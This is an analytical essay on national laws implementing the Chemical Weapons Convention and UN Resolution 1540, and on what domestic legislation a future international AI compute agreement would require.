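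A common objection to model laws is that a text written for no particular country will fit badly into any actual legal system. It may give powers to an office that does not exist, or assume court procedures the country does not use. The *Prohibition on Chemical Weapons Act 2025* (Nitijela of the Marshall Islands, 2025) partly supports both this objection and the view that drafters can deal with it.

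The drafters adapted the law carefully in several places. They made the environmental protection authority the contact point for the treaty "notwithstanding" a section of the Foreign Affairs Act of 2007, a conflict that a foreign adviser could easily have missed. They also filled a gap in the OPCW's shorter kit by explaining how to get a search warrant. Officials must first ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses, they apply to a court through the Attorney General's office, using an entry power in the country's 1984 environmental law. The act also sets a penalty for violating its general ban on anything the treaty prohibits states from doing, which the kit does not.

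Other provisions contain faulty cross-references. The definition of the national authority refers to "Section 4", but Section 104 designates it. The error is probably left over from a text with different numbering, and a court would have little trouble with it. Section 116, on inspections, could cause more difficulty. It lets international inspectors enter any facility "described in Section 116", but it describes no facilities. A judge could probably work out what parliament meant, because another section makes sites connected with scheduled chemicals subject to the treaty's verification measures. Still, a company could use the error to try to delay an inspection.

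Nobody seems to have compared the penalties with each other, either. Using a chemical weapon carries up to 25 years in prison, and so does failing to file a required report on scheduled chemicals. The maximum fines do differ, at $100,000 for a first weapons offence and $25,000 for the missing report. When a sample text leaves the prison terms blank, as the OPCW's does, the drafter has to decide how serious each offence is and can easily enter the same number everywhere.

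A reviewer who compares each provision with the treaty might not catch any of this, because the treaty does not set prison terms or affect whether section numbers match. Someone who knows the country's legislation also has to read the whole bill before parliament votes.

The usual reply to the objection is to tailor the help to each country. The OPCW says that the 2013 criteria let it move from a "one-size-fits-all" to a "tailor-made" approach, because it can now see which measures each state lacks. It says this has already had a favorable effect, but it does not compare states that received tailored help with states that did not. In *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a joint statement by staff of VERTIC and the African NGO AFRICSIS, Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) argue that direct help suited to each state works best because every national legal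 system is unique. They have practical experience of this work, but they also have an interest in promoting it, since they ask states to consider funding NGOs that provide such help.

Walsh and colleagues still recommend model laws, together with gap analysis. A law written entirely to suit local conditions takes more work and may depart from the treaty. It would be sensible to copy the definitions and prohibitions closely, since these need to mean the same thing in every country, and to have local lawyers write the parts on government offices, warrants and penalties.

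## The 2003 action plan and what followed

The OPCW reviews draft laws and invites politicians to The Hague one country at a time. In October 2003 the states parties also agreed on a plan of action, under which every state that still lacked a proper implementing law was supposed to have one by November 2005.

### The position in 2003

The states parties hold a special conference about every five years to review how the CWC is working. The first ran from 28 April to 9 May 2003. Shortly before it, *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sims, 2003) called the state of national laws "unacceptable". Only 42 states, or 28 percent, had laws covering all the key areas. Of the 86 states that had answered an OPCW questionnaire, 11 had no law enforcing even the treaty's basic prohibitions. The United Kingdom told the conference that the situation was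 "profoundly troubling" and did little to deter terrorism.

The review conference agreed that the states would develop a plan at their next regular session, in October. The baseline comes from a report that the Director-General prepared for that session, the OPCW's *Report on National Implementation Measures* (2003). By 11 September 2003, 51 of the 153 states parties, exactly a third, had reported laws covering all six areas that the OPCW then treated as key:

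- the treaty's basic prohibitions, with penalties
- jurisdiction over nationals abroad
- the full definition of a chemical weapon
- penalties for breaking the rules on scheduled chemicals
- end-use certificates for Schedule 3 exports
- penalties for failing to report declarable activities

The OPCW knew little about many of the other states. On 1 July it wrote to 97 of them to ask how their laws were progressing and what help they needed. Its staff followed up by fax, email and telephone and met 67 delegations, but only 33 states replied. Earlier letters suggest that some governments did not see the need for a new law. Azerbaijan had pointed out that its constitution makes treaties part of national law, and Dominica expected to prosecute people who made chemical weapons under its Biological Weapons Act. The Cook Islands had a draft, but "other more immediate priorities" had kept it out of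 parliament.

### The terms of the plan

The Conference of the States Parties adopted the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* on 24 October 2003. First, states that wanted help would tell the Technical Secretariat what kind they needed, preferably before 1 March 2004, and states that could give help would say by the same date what they could offer. The Secretariat would report on the problems and the available support to the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body. The Secretariat had to pay for its share of the work out of its approved budget and voluntary contributions.

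Each state would then set its own steps and target dates, leading to enactment no later than the Conference's session in November 2005. The steps were to include naming a national authority, enacting the law and sending the OPCW the full text. The Conference set the November date "without prejudice" to the treaty's own timelines, so it did not give any state a legal extension.

The Secretariat would report on progress to every second session of the Council and to the Conference in 2004. In November 2005 the Conference would review the results and decide on "any appropriate measures to be taken, if necessary", to ensure that all states complied.

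That last phrase was a compromise with India and Iran, which had threatened to block consensus on the plan, according to Scoop's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2003), an American diplomatic cable that the New Zealand news site republished. The American ambassador and the Spanish diplomat leading the talks met both delegations to settle two points. India and Iran accepted that it was "imperative" for states to meet the target date, and that the Conference would decide on appropriate measures if some did not. In return, the text did not refer, directly or indirectly, to Article XII, which lets the Conference restrict the rights of a state that fails to correct a compliance problem.

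The American diplomats noted that this wording left the Conference free to choose later between more help, more time and punishment. Their cable gives only one side of the bargaining, but the vague wording probably made the plan possible. It also meant that a state that did nothing could not tell what consequences, if any, it would face.

### The first year

Spence (2005), a researcher based at the OPCW in The Hague, followed the plan in *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation*. The number of states with complete laws rose from 51 in September 2003 to 53 in June 2004, then fell to 52 by the end of October. Because new states kept joining the treaty, the share with complete laws fell from 33 to 31 percent.

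By the end of October 2004, only 46 states had told the OPCW about any steps or target dates, and most of these had given too little detail for the Secretariat to plan its help. The exchange of help went somewhat better. The Secretariat had received 23 formal requests, 26 states had offered or provided assistance, and up to 60 states had received some help from the Secretariat. Its largest problem was follow-up, because it could run a workshop or comment on a draft but lacked the capacity to keep working with the same country afterwards.

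Spence cautions that the count of complete laws understates progress, since several states had drafts in parliament or under review at the OPCW. The number of national authorities also rose, from 123 to 136. But this was probably the easiest part of the plan, because a government can often designate an office as its national authority without a vote in parliament.

In November 2004, the Conference responded to the slow start with a decision that mostly repeated the plan. It urged states that had not reported to do so and asked for more offers of help.

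### The deadline and the decisions up to 2009

Many states missed the November 2005 deadline. In a statement to the Conference, reproduced in Scoop's *10 Conference Of States Parties to the OPCW*, the United States proposed a grace period, with OPCW oversight, for states that were working conscientiously on their laws, and time-limited measures to get the attention of those "still sleeping". It warned that if the plan lapsed, states would have to consider other ways of ensuring compliance, individually as well as collectively.

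On 11 November the Conference continued the effort by adopting the OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action* (2005). In the preamble, members recalled their promise to consider appropriate measures and mentioned UN resolutions that call on states to carry out the disarmament treaties they have joined.

Scoop's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, a 2007 cable from American diplomats, reports that members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, were linking Article VII to Article XI, on trade and technical cooperation in chemistry, and wanted an action plan for Article XI too. This was reasonable for a country with little chemical industry, which has to pass a law and may see few benefits from the treaty in return. It also meant that states wanting a tougher decision on national laws would have had to concede something elsewhere.

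In a 2007 decision, the Conference urged states without complete laws to tell the OPCW what steps they were taking. In its 2008 progress report, the OPCW counted 72 states that had never sent it the text of any implementing law, down from 79 at the start of the reporting period. Nine states had sent texts for the first time, but the total fell by only seven, presumably because new members had joined without sending any.

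In December 2009 the Conference adopted the decision that still governs the work. According to the OPCW's summary, it "strongly reaffirmed" the duty to legislate, urged states to keep reporting their steps, encouraged the Secretariat to keep helping on request, and invited the Secretariat to publish the status of national laws every year. The summary mentions no new target date. In practice, the "appropriate measures" of 2003 had become annual reporting and voluntary help.

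The OPCW can take away a member's rights, but it appears never to have done so because a state lacked an implementing law. The OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) records that the Conference "considered and noted" that year's three reports on national laws. At the same session, the Conference considered a draft decision to restore rights that Syria had lost in 2021, and AP reported in July 2026 that Syria had its vote back. Syria also had no reported implementing law, but the 2021 decision was about its possession and use of chemical weapons.

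### The new criteria of 2013

The states parties replaced the six key areas with the seven initial measures in 2013. A country's status could change that year without any change in its law, so figures from before and after are hard to compare. The six areas included penalties for failing to report declarable activities, which matter mostly where there is a chemical industry. Under the new criteria, the rules on declaring chemical production are additional measures for states with declarable plants. The seven initial measures include a national authority and a legal basis for regulations, which the six areas left out.

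| Date | Criteria | States parties | Complete laws | Partial laws | No law reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | Old | 145 | 39 (27%) | – | – |
| September 2003 | Old | 153 | 51 (33%) | – | – |
| October 2004 | Old | 166 | 52 (31%) | – | – |
| 2013 | New | 189 | 107 (57%) | 35 | 47 |
| July 2024 | New | 193 | 128 (66%) | 36 | 29 |
| July 2025 | New | 193 | 130 (67%) | 36 | 27 |

The group with partial laws has stayed almost the same size since 2013, because about as many states have entered it as have left. Many of these states have already made chemical weapons a crime. In 2025, 153 states reported the full set of basic prohibitions and 150 reported the penalties for breaking them. Fewer had complete rules for reporting trade in scheduled chemicals, and 133 covered imports and exports of Schedule 2 chemicals. A country with no chemical industry probably finds it easier to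 add a criminal offence to existing law than to set up a reporting system that customs officers have to run.

Regions differed widely from the start. The 2004 group sizes below are calculated from Spence's percentages, and the change of criteria affects this comparison too.

| Regional group | Complete laws, August 2004 (old criteria) | Complete laws, July 2025 (new criteria) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 4 of 41 | 25 of 52 |
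| Asia | 9 of 42 | 38 of 56 |
| Eastern Europe | 13 of 25 | 23 of 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 of 26 | 18 of 33 |
| Western European and other states | 23 of 30 | 26 of 29 |

Eastern Europe is the only regional group in which every state has a complete law. Africa has many more complete laws than the 4 it started with, but 27 of the 63 states still without one are African.

### How far to trust the figures

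The OPCW's figures depend on what governments report. Each spring the Secretariat asks every state for an update, and if a state does not answer, its status generally stays as it was. The OPCW received only 53 replies in both 2014 and 2015, so the counts for those years must have relied heavily on old information. It received 140 replies in 2024 and 136 in 2025.

The states with no reported law are the ones the OPCW most needs to hear from, but they are the least likely to answer. According to the OPCW, 14 of the 29 such states replied in 2024, and only 9 of the remaining 27 did in 2025. Some may have passed a law without telling the OPCW.

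The counts can also be too high. Some governments have reported less complete laws than they reported in earlier years, which the OPCW puts down partly to poor record-keeping. The number of states said to have rules for the initial declaration of industrial facilities fell from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025. It seems unlikely that so many countries repealed their rules, so the 2013 figure was probably too high.

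The Secretariat checks some of what it receives. In 2025 it added the Philippines and Samoa to the list of countries with complete laws after reviewing their submissions and other information about their legal frameworks. But a government can dispute its entry. In 2003 Iran asked for a correction to show that its law covered all the key areas. A complete law may also go unenforced.

### The pace since 2013

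Between 2013 and 2025, the number of states with complete laws rose from 107 to 130, or about 1.9 a year. At that pace, the remaining 63 states would need about 33 years, until roughly 2058. The number with no reported law fell proportionally faster, from 47 to 27, and would reach zero in about 16 years if it kept falling by the same number each year.

The 33-year figure is only a rough guide, because the 2013 count it starts from is doubtful. That year the OPCW counted 107 states with complete laws, which should include every initial measure, but only 95 with a legal basis for regulations and 94 with the treaty's definition of toxic chemicals. The totals for individual measures may have been incomplete, or the OPCW may have accepted some laws that lacked a separate clause. If the overall count was too high and the true figure was at most 94, the gain since then is at least 36 states, or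 three a year, and the remaining 63 would need about 21 years at that rate. The discrepancy had gone by 2025, when at least 132 states had each measure.

Two more states had complete laws in July 2025 than a year earlier, so the latest figures show no sign that adoption is speeding up. The next count, for 31 July 2026, was due before the Conference session that opened on 23 November, according to the Times of Oman's *Oman participates in Conference of States Parties* (2026). It should include the Marshall Islands' law of October 2025. As of early December 2026, no new decision on Article VII from that session appears to be public. The subject remains on the OPCW's agenda, and a Peruvian diplomat briefed the Council on it in March (OPCW, 2026).

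### Why progress was faster at first

Both before and after the criteria changed, the OPCW reported how many states had sent it the text of at least some of their implementing measures, although it has worded this figure slightly differently over the years. The number rose from 63 in 2003 to 130 in 2013, almost seven a year, and then to 159 in 2025, between two and three a year. The slowdown therefore seems to be real, and not just a result of the new criteria.

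Judging by the timing, the action plan doesn't explain the faster first decade very well. The number of complete laws rose by 12 in the eleven months before the states adopted the plan and by one in the year after. Much of the earlier rise probably came from better information. The OPCW sent out a questionnaire on penal laws in 2002, which 100 states had answered by September 2003, and it used the answers to decide whose laws were complete. The plan also asked states to send in their texts, so some of the later rise must consist of laws that already existed. However, a law can take many years to pass, so the plan may have started work that only showed up after 2005.

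In April 2004, six months after the states adopted the plan, the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which also requires states to legislate against chemical weapons. Spence thought the resolution boosted the OPCW's efforts. The two campaigns began so close together, and pressed the same governments for such similar laws, that their effects are very hard to separate.

Donor money may also have contributed. In July 2009 the Council of the European Union (2009) approved another round of support for the OPCW, partly to advance work on Article VII. But donors kept funding this kind of work while the pace fell, so a lack of money does not obviously explain the slowdown.

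States that sought help early may have done better than others. In the part of its alphabetical list from Albania to Eritrea, the OPCW's 2003 report notes a request for help, or OPCW comments on a draft, for ten states. By 2025 seven of them had complete laws: Azerbaijan, Bangladesh, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, the Cook Islands and Côte d'Ivoire. Brunei had a partial law, and Benin and Eritrea had none. If all 51 states with complete laws in 2003 still had them in 2025, then about 56 percent of today's other members had adopted complete laws by 2025. Seven out of ten is a higher share, but the sample is tiny, and governments that asked for help were probably keener to have a law in the first place.

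The simplest explanation for the later slowdown is that the easier countries went first. This fits the regional figures and the case of Eritrea, which told the OPCW in 2003 that it would soon enact "appropriate legislation" and had still not begun a draft in 2025. It fits Andorra less well, because the difficulty there is that the legislation is a low priority. In June 2003 Andorra reported that a parliamentary committee was drafting an amendment to the penal code, but 22 years later its law still covered only some of the initial measures.

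Cases like Andorra's suggest that the lack of a deadline also matters, because the Conference has mostly just noted the figures since 2009. But the 2005 deadline, which carried no stated penalty, produced few complete laws in its first year. The states parties have never tried a deadline with a known consequence, so the CWC's history can't show whether one would work.

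## How Resolution 1540 requires laws and arranges help

The CWC binds only the states that join it. In contrast, UN Security Council decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to international peace, bind every UN member, including those that had no vote on them. On 28 April 2004, the Council used this power in Resolution 1540 to require all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups and smugglers.

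The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* traces the resolution to fears of terrorism after September 2001 and to a growing private trade in weapons technology. In February 2004 the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that sold nuclear technology to governments. The existing treaties had different members and different rules, so a supplier could look for a country with weak laws. The resolution also binds the four UN members that are still not parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan).

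### The duties in the resolution

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) has twelve operative paragraphs. The first three begin with "Decides", the Council's usual word for a binding obligation.

Paragraph 1 forbids states to give any form of support to non-state actors that try to make, obtain, move or use these weapons or their means of delivery, such as missiles and drones. A state can comply without taking any action.

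Paragraph 2 requires a criminal law or something close to it. Every state must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using the weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing. So a bank clerk who knowingly handles payment for a nerve agent should be committing an offence in every country.

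Paragraph 3 covers the materials and equipment from which people make the weapons. Each state must:

- account for these items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport
- protect them physically
- police its borders against illegal trafficking and brokering
- control exports, re-exports, transit and trans-shipment (moving goods from one carrier to another on the way), check end users, and set criminal or civil penalties for violations

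The last of these duties applies even to countries that make no dangerous goods. If a shipment of centrifuge parts changes ships in a free port, the port state needs a law that lets customs officers stop it.

The resolution leaves many decisions to national drafters. It defines "non-State actor", "means of delivery" and "related materials", but not a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, so a drafter has to borrow the CWC's definition or write one. It sets no prison terms and no deadline for passing the laws. According to the Stimson Center, many people have questioned the words "appropriate" and "effective" because countries differ over what is appropriate, although sharing model laws has helped them reach a common understanding.

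Paragraph 5 protects existing treaties, so the resolution does not change the rights and duties of CWC members or the responsibilities of the OPCW. Much of paragraph 2 repeats what Article VII of the CWC requires of members, but the resolution's duties on transit, brokering and financing are more explicit than the treaty's.

In paragraph 7, the Council recognizes that some states may need assistance and "invites" states that can help to do so in response to specific requests. The resolution does not require any state to help, and it provides no money for assistance.

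### The Council as a world legislature

Resolution 1540 imposed legal duties on states without asking them to join a treaty, and India objected during the drafting. According to the Stimson Center, India had "basic concerns" about the Security Council's growing tendency to legislate for the whole world and asked "who will monitor the monitors?"

The Council had usually used Chapter VII against a particular danger, for instance by imposing sanctions on one country until it changed its conduct. Resolution 1540 instead sets general rules for all states, with no end date, as a statute does. The Council had done something similar in 2001, when it required all states to criminalize the financing of terrorism. Only the Council's fifteen members voted on Resolution 1540, and any of the five permanent members could have vetoed it. All five have nuclear weapons, but the resolution's duties concern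 non-state actors, so it did not affect their arsenals. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes the text as having evolved into a code of conduct that these five could agree on.

The legal reply is that states agree under the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions when they join the UN, so they have consented in advance. A 2004 briefing paper from Chatham House, a London research institute, points out that the Council followed its 1992 declaration in treating the spread of these weapons as a threat to peace, and could therefore adopt binding rules under Chapter VII. The resolution also leaves states to pass the laws themselves, "in accordance with their national procedures". To meet the objections, the Council added references to cooperation through international and regional organizations.

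This reply is fairly strong on whether the Council had the power, but it does not really answer India's question about who checks the Council. Most states have gone along with the resolution. India has had a general law on weapons of mass destruction since 2005, and in February 2026 it trained more than 20 officials from nine Asian and African countries to carry out the resolution, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026). But states may have accepted the resolution partly because it leaves them so much freedom. They might resist one that specified exact limits or sent inspectors.

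### From national report to action plan

The Council set up the 1540 Committee, which consists of all 15 Council members, to follow up on the resolution. The Committee's mandate was originally for no more than two years, but the Council has since extended it to November 2032. A small Group of Experts does much of the detailed work.

A state's first task is to send a national report on the steps it has taken or plans to take. The resolution "calls upon" states to send their first reports within six months, wording that lawyers usually read as weaker than "decides". By November 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had reported at least once, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). Many reports are old: Liberia's last one dates from 2013, and Cambodia's from 2018.

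The experts enter the information in a matrix, a large table of the measures that the resolution requires. For each measure, the table shows which national law contains it and how the state enforces that law. An empty cell may mean that the country has no such law, or only that the experts have not found it. The Committee doesn't use the matrix to grade compliance, but the Stimson Center considers it instrumental in helping states understand what they have to do. This is plausible given how general the resolution is. For comparison, VERTIC's survey template for the CWC alone lists 163 measures.

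A state that finds gaps can send the Committee a request for assistance. In January 2025 the Committee published a voluntary template for these requests. The Committee passes the requests on to states and organizations that have offered help, and tries to find a match.

VERTIC's *Legislative assistance to implement UN Security Council 1540* directs states to specialists for help drafting laws on each kind of weapon: the OPCW for chemical weapons, a small UN unit for the biological weapons treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear law. A country that wants one law covering all three kinds of weapon may have to coordinate advice from all three bodies, unless it turns to VERTIC for an omnibus law.

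A state can also write a voluntary national action plan, which lists its priorities and who will deal with them. Costa Rica began work on one at a workshop in August 2025, led by the Organization of American States with US support. Germany paid for a second workshop in April 2026, where more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and other institutions worked on turning the priorities into concrete measures. Costa Rica's contact point for the resolution hoped to finish the plan in 2026, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #2* (2025). Getting these institutions to agree on who does what is useful, but Costa Rica will still have to pass any laws the plan calls for.

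### Requests made and met

| Step | Latest count |
|---|---|
| First national report | 185 of 193 states (November 2025) |
| National contact point | 157 states (March 2026) |
| Action plans | 48 plans from 39 states (November 2025) |
| New requests for assistance | 5 in 2025, up to November |
| Registered offers of assistance | 46 states and 20 organizations (November 2025) |

States have made few requests for help. The 1540 Committee received one request that needed matching with a provider in 2022 and four in 2023. In 2023 it also received five requests for help drafting an action plan and one for help with a national report. The requests in 2025 included those from Madagascar, Benin and Guatemala, according to the 1540 Committee's *What's New?* (2025). In August 2025 the chair told the Council about 33 requests from 24 states, according to the United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*, a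 press summary. This is probably a total over several years.

The number of requests that led to help is harder to establish. In the November 2025 briefing, the chair counted new requests and registered providers but did not say how many requests were met or how many laws were passed as a result. The OPCW's records are much better on this point, because they at least show whether a country that received help later had a complete law.

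In 2022, the Council recognized that many states still needed assistance and told the Committee to review how well the matching system worked. In November 2024, the Committee approved changes meant to share requests and deliver help faster. The five requests made in 2025 are too few to show whether the changes worked.

There does not seem to be a general shortage of offers, given 66 registered providers and five new requests. Some states probably go straight to the OPCW or VERTIC, and the Committee's count may miss those requests. Others may have nobody responsible for asking. In 2020 a survey reached 105 of the 123 national contact points then registered, and only 34 replied. According to the Stimson Center, many had difficulty with reporting and were unclear about their role. An offer can also be of the wrong kind, such as customs training for a ministry that needs a criminal law.

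The experts can do little to steer states towards the most urgent gaps. The Stimson Center says that the experts are not allowed to directly suggest how a particular state should carry out the resolution, and that the Committee has no systematic way to assess risks. A state's priorities therefore depend on what it already cares about and where it can easily get support. NGOs have partly made up for this by suggesting priorities.

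General guidance has also been slow to arrive. In 2011 the Council asked the Committee to consider producing a technical reference guide, and the Committee adopted its first one on 8 September 2025. The guide is voluntary and covers only export controls. Drafters who want similar guidance on the prohibitions in paragraph 2 still have to use the OPCW's kits or go to an NGO.

### The Committee in 2026

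The Committee also depends on the politics of the Council, whose members must agree each year on who will chair its committees. In 2025 they did not agree until 29 May, according to the *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council. In 2026 they had not appointed any chairs by 19 August. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) links the deadlock to a dispute over who should lead the committee on Iran sanctions, and to a wider disagreement over bringing those sanctions back.

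The dispute was unrelated to Resolution 1540, but it also left the 1540 Committee without a chair. The country holding the Council's presidency each month filled in. The Council's elected and incoming members said in a joint statement that the missing chairs had disrupted the committees' work and delayed decisions (Latvian Foreign Ministry, *Joint press stakeout on subsidiary bodies*).

In 2025, the Committee's members went through six drafts of an annual program of work without agreeing on any. In 2026, the United Kingdom, vice-chair since 2011, helped them agree on the first draft with only minor changes. A British diplomat who worked on it told UNODA that the draft deliberately avoided subjects likely to cause disagreement. Avoiding such subjects is a sensible way to keep a committee running, but it makes difficult reforms less likely.

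The Group of Experts is also short of people. It should have nine members but had six in March 2026, according to Security Council Report's *What's In Blue* (2026). The vacancies and cuts to UN staff come as the Committee works on a comprehensive review, due in 2027, of how states are carrying out the resolution. The Committee agreed on the method in December 2025 and has started to update the matrices, asking states to send new information by the end of May 2026. The review should show more clearly which laws exist, at least for states that reply.

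### Malaysia's trade law and AI chips

A law passed because of Resolution 1540 can later serve other purposes. Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 controls the export, transit, trans-shipment and brokering of sensitive goods, as paragraph 3 of the resolution requires. Malaysia also had its own reason to act, because a factory there had made centrifuge parts for Khan's network, though the factory said it did not know what they were for. The act's long title mentions only international obligations in general, but the trade ministry has presented the act as Malaysia's way of meeting its duties under the resolution.

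On 14 July 2025 the ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of American origin, or moving them through Malaysia, would immediately need a permit under the act. The chips were not on Malaysia's list of strategic items, so the ministry relied on a "catch-all" section, which requires exporters to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know or have reason to suspect that an unlisted item will be misused. It said this closed a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list. The list may have changed since.

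Resolution 1540 did not require this rule. A more likely motive is pressure from the United States, which was then pushing other countries to stop its chips from passing through them to China. But because parliament had passed a broad act 15 years earlier, the ministry could respond with an announcement instead of a bill.

This faster route is easier to challenge legally. The drafters wrote the catch-all section with weapons of mass destruction in mind, so an exporter selling chips to an ordinary cloud company could argue that it does not apply. Putting the chips on the list would be safer. The permits also cover only chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, so a chip that stays in a Malaysian data center needs none, even if a customer abroad rents it to train a model.

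Not every host state could do what Malaysia did. UNODA reports that only six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, have national export control laws.

### What the resolution lacks for AI

The most serious gap in Resolution 1540 is that it provides for no international inspection. The Committee relies mainly on information that governments send it. Its experts have no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted. In the year to November 2025 they visited four countries, all of which had invited them to help with action plans.

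This matters less for chemical and nuclear material, because the OPCW and the IAEA carry out inspections under their own agreements. No comparable body inspects AI data centers. If the Council copied Resolution 1540 for AI, a host state could report that its operators were obeying a limit on training runs, and other states would have no agreed way to check. The Council can order inspections, as it did in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but that was a measure against one defeated country. Permanent inspections in many countries, including the Council's permanent members, would be a much larger step.

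The resolution also does not require states to declare individual facilities. States report their laws, so a country can fill in every cell of its matrix without telling the Committee how many chemical plants it has. Under an AI agreement, other states would want to know where the large data centers are and how many chips they hold.

A drafter would also have to change the definition of a non-state actor. The resolution defines it as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. That makes sense for nerve agents, which no private company should be making for its own purposes. But the largest AI projects may belong to governments or to companies working with their approval, and a rule using this definition would probably not cover them.

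The resolution covers AI chips only partly. "Related materials" include equipment on national control lists, but only if someone could use it to design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. A powerful chip might qualify because it can run weapons simulations. The resolution would then require countries to control who obtains the chip, but not to limit its use in training large AI models. Paragraph 6 leaves control lists to each country, so two host states could set different thresholds for controlling the same chip.

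The UN's current work on AI under the resolution has a similar focus. In 2025 UNODA and the University of Warwick started 1540 TechHorizon, an initiative on how AI and other new technologies affect the spread of weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that year that AI combined with chemical synthesis or biological research could help non-state actors make weapons. UNODA has also proposed an AI tool to help officials recognize controlled goods. This work concerns AI as an aid to making weapons or to stopping them, and would not give a host state a reason to count the chips in a data center.

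## What an AI implementing law would cover and who would write it

An implementing law has to follow the text of its treaty, and no AI treaty with inspections exists yet. The most detailed draft appears to be *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Their agreement would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate compliance checks. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would set policy and could veto the body's decisions.

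Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence could plausibly lead to human extinction, that AI companies are not on track to make it safe, and that the halt may have to last for decades. They accept that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist, and they describe their numbers as guesses. A government that doubts any of these beliefs would probably want a weaker agreement, but even one that limited training and let inspectors into data centers would need many of the same legal powers.

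The draft's main limits are on training, measured in FLOP. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require advance approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of existing models could not exceed 10²³ FLOP. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

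### Which duties need a statute

The draft expressly mentions statutes only for research penalties, so the second column below is a judgment about what each duty would require in practice.

| Duty on the state | Does it need a statute? |
|---|---|
| Prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence on its territory | Yes, to create the ban and the penalties |
| Stop training above the limits | Yes |
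| Report runs above 10²² FLOP beforehand, with code and data | Yes, because companies hold the information |
| Move all large clusters into declared facilities and keep a register | Yes, including powers over private property |
| Track sales and transfers of AI chips | Yes, unless existing trade law covers domestic sales |
| Accept continuous checks on site, and switch off chips whose use nobody can verify | Yes |
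| Ban certain AI research and set up an agency to enforce the ban | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers and void contract terms that silence them | Yes, in employment and contract law |
| Answer other states' concerns about compliance | No, but officials need the power to obtain the facts |
| Remove or disable all large clusters before leaving the agreement | Yes |

The powers over private property may be the hardest to get through a parliament. Scher and colleagues would let large data centers stay where they are, in private ownership, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. They suggest that the US government could take property for this purpose under the Constitution if it paid compensation. Unusually, a state leaving the agreement must give 12 months' notice and get rid of its large clusters in that time, so its law would have to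 keep binding operators after the government had decided to withdraw.

The draft has no general counterpart to Article VII of the CWC. Its Article I comes closest, requiring each party to prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders and carry out all its other obligations. Article IX requires a domestic agency and penalties, but only for restricted research. The draft would therefore expressly require a state to punish a scientist who worked on a forbidden training method, but not to punish a company that hid a thousand chips. It also would not require states to apply their penal law to nationals abroad, help other states with prosecutions or report their laws to the treaty body.

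Article I arguably implies some of this, but it seems unwise to rely on implication, because many states were slow to legislate even though the CWC spells these duties out. Scher and colleagues evidently expect national laws, since they cite the American chemical weapons law of 1998 as a precedent for restricting private industry. A short additional article could require such laws.

### The Council of Europe's convention

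The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the only AI treaty with a general duty to implement, and it has no inspections. Each party must adopt or maintain "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give effect to the whole convention, have an independent body to oversee compliance at home, and report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that.

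A host state could probably meet these duties without giving anybody a new right to enter a data center. For private companies, it can apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". It does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and the convention does not cover national defence. The convention also excludes most research and development on AI systems not yet available for use, which would leave out many of the training runs that Scher and colleagues want to control.

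Sixteen countries and the European Union had signed the convention after the first year, according to the journal eucrim. The signatories include Canada and Japan, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have agreed to be bound. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

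### What brings a site under the law

A drafter has at least four ways to decide which sites and activities the law applies to:

- **Number of chips:** Inspectors can count chips, but a new chip may do several times the work of an old one.
- **Computing capacity:** The draft converts all chips into H100-equivalents, each worth 989 trillion operations a second. This treats different chips alike, but an official has to keep the conversion table up to date.
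- **Electric power:** Power companies already meter it, and a very large draw can reveal an undeclared site. But an aluminium smelter also uses a lot of power, while 16 H100s use only about 11 kilowatts.
- **Size of the training run:** This is closest to the risk the draft is about, but the operator of a data center may not know what a customer is training.

Scher and colleagues use both capacity and training size, which makes sense because the operator can be held responsible for the chips and the customer for the training run.

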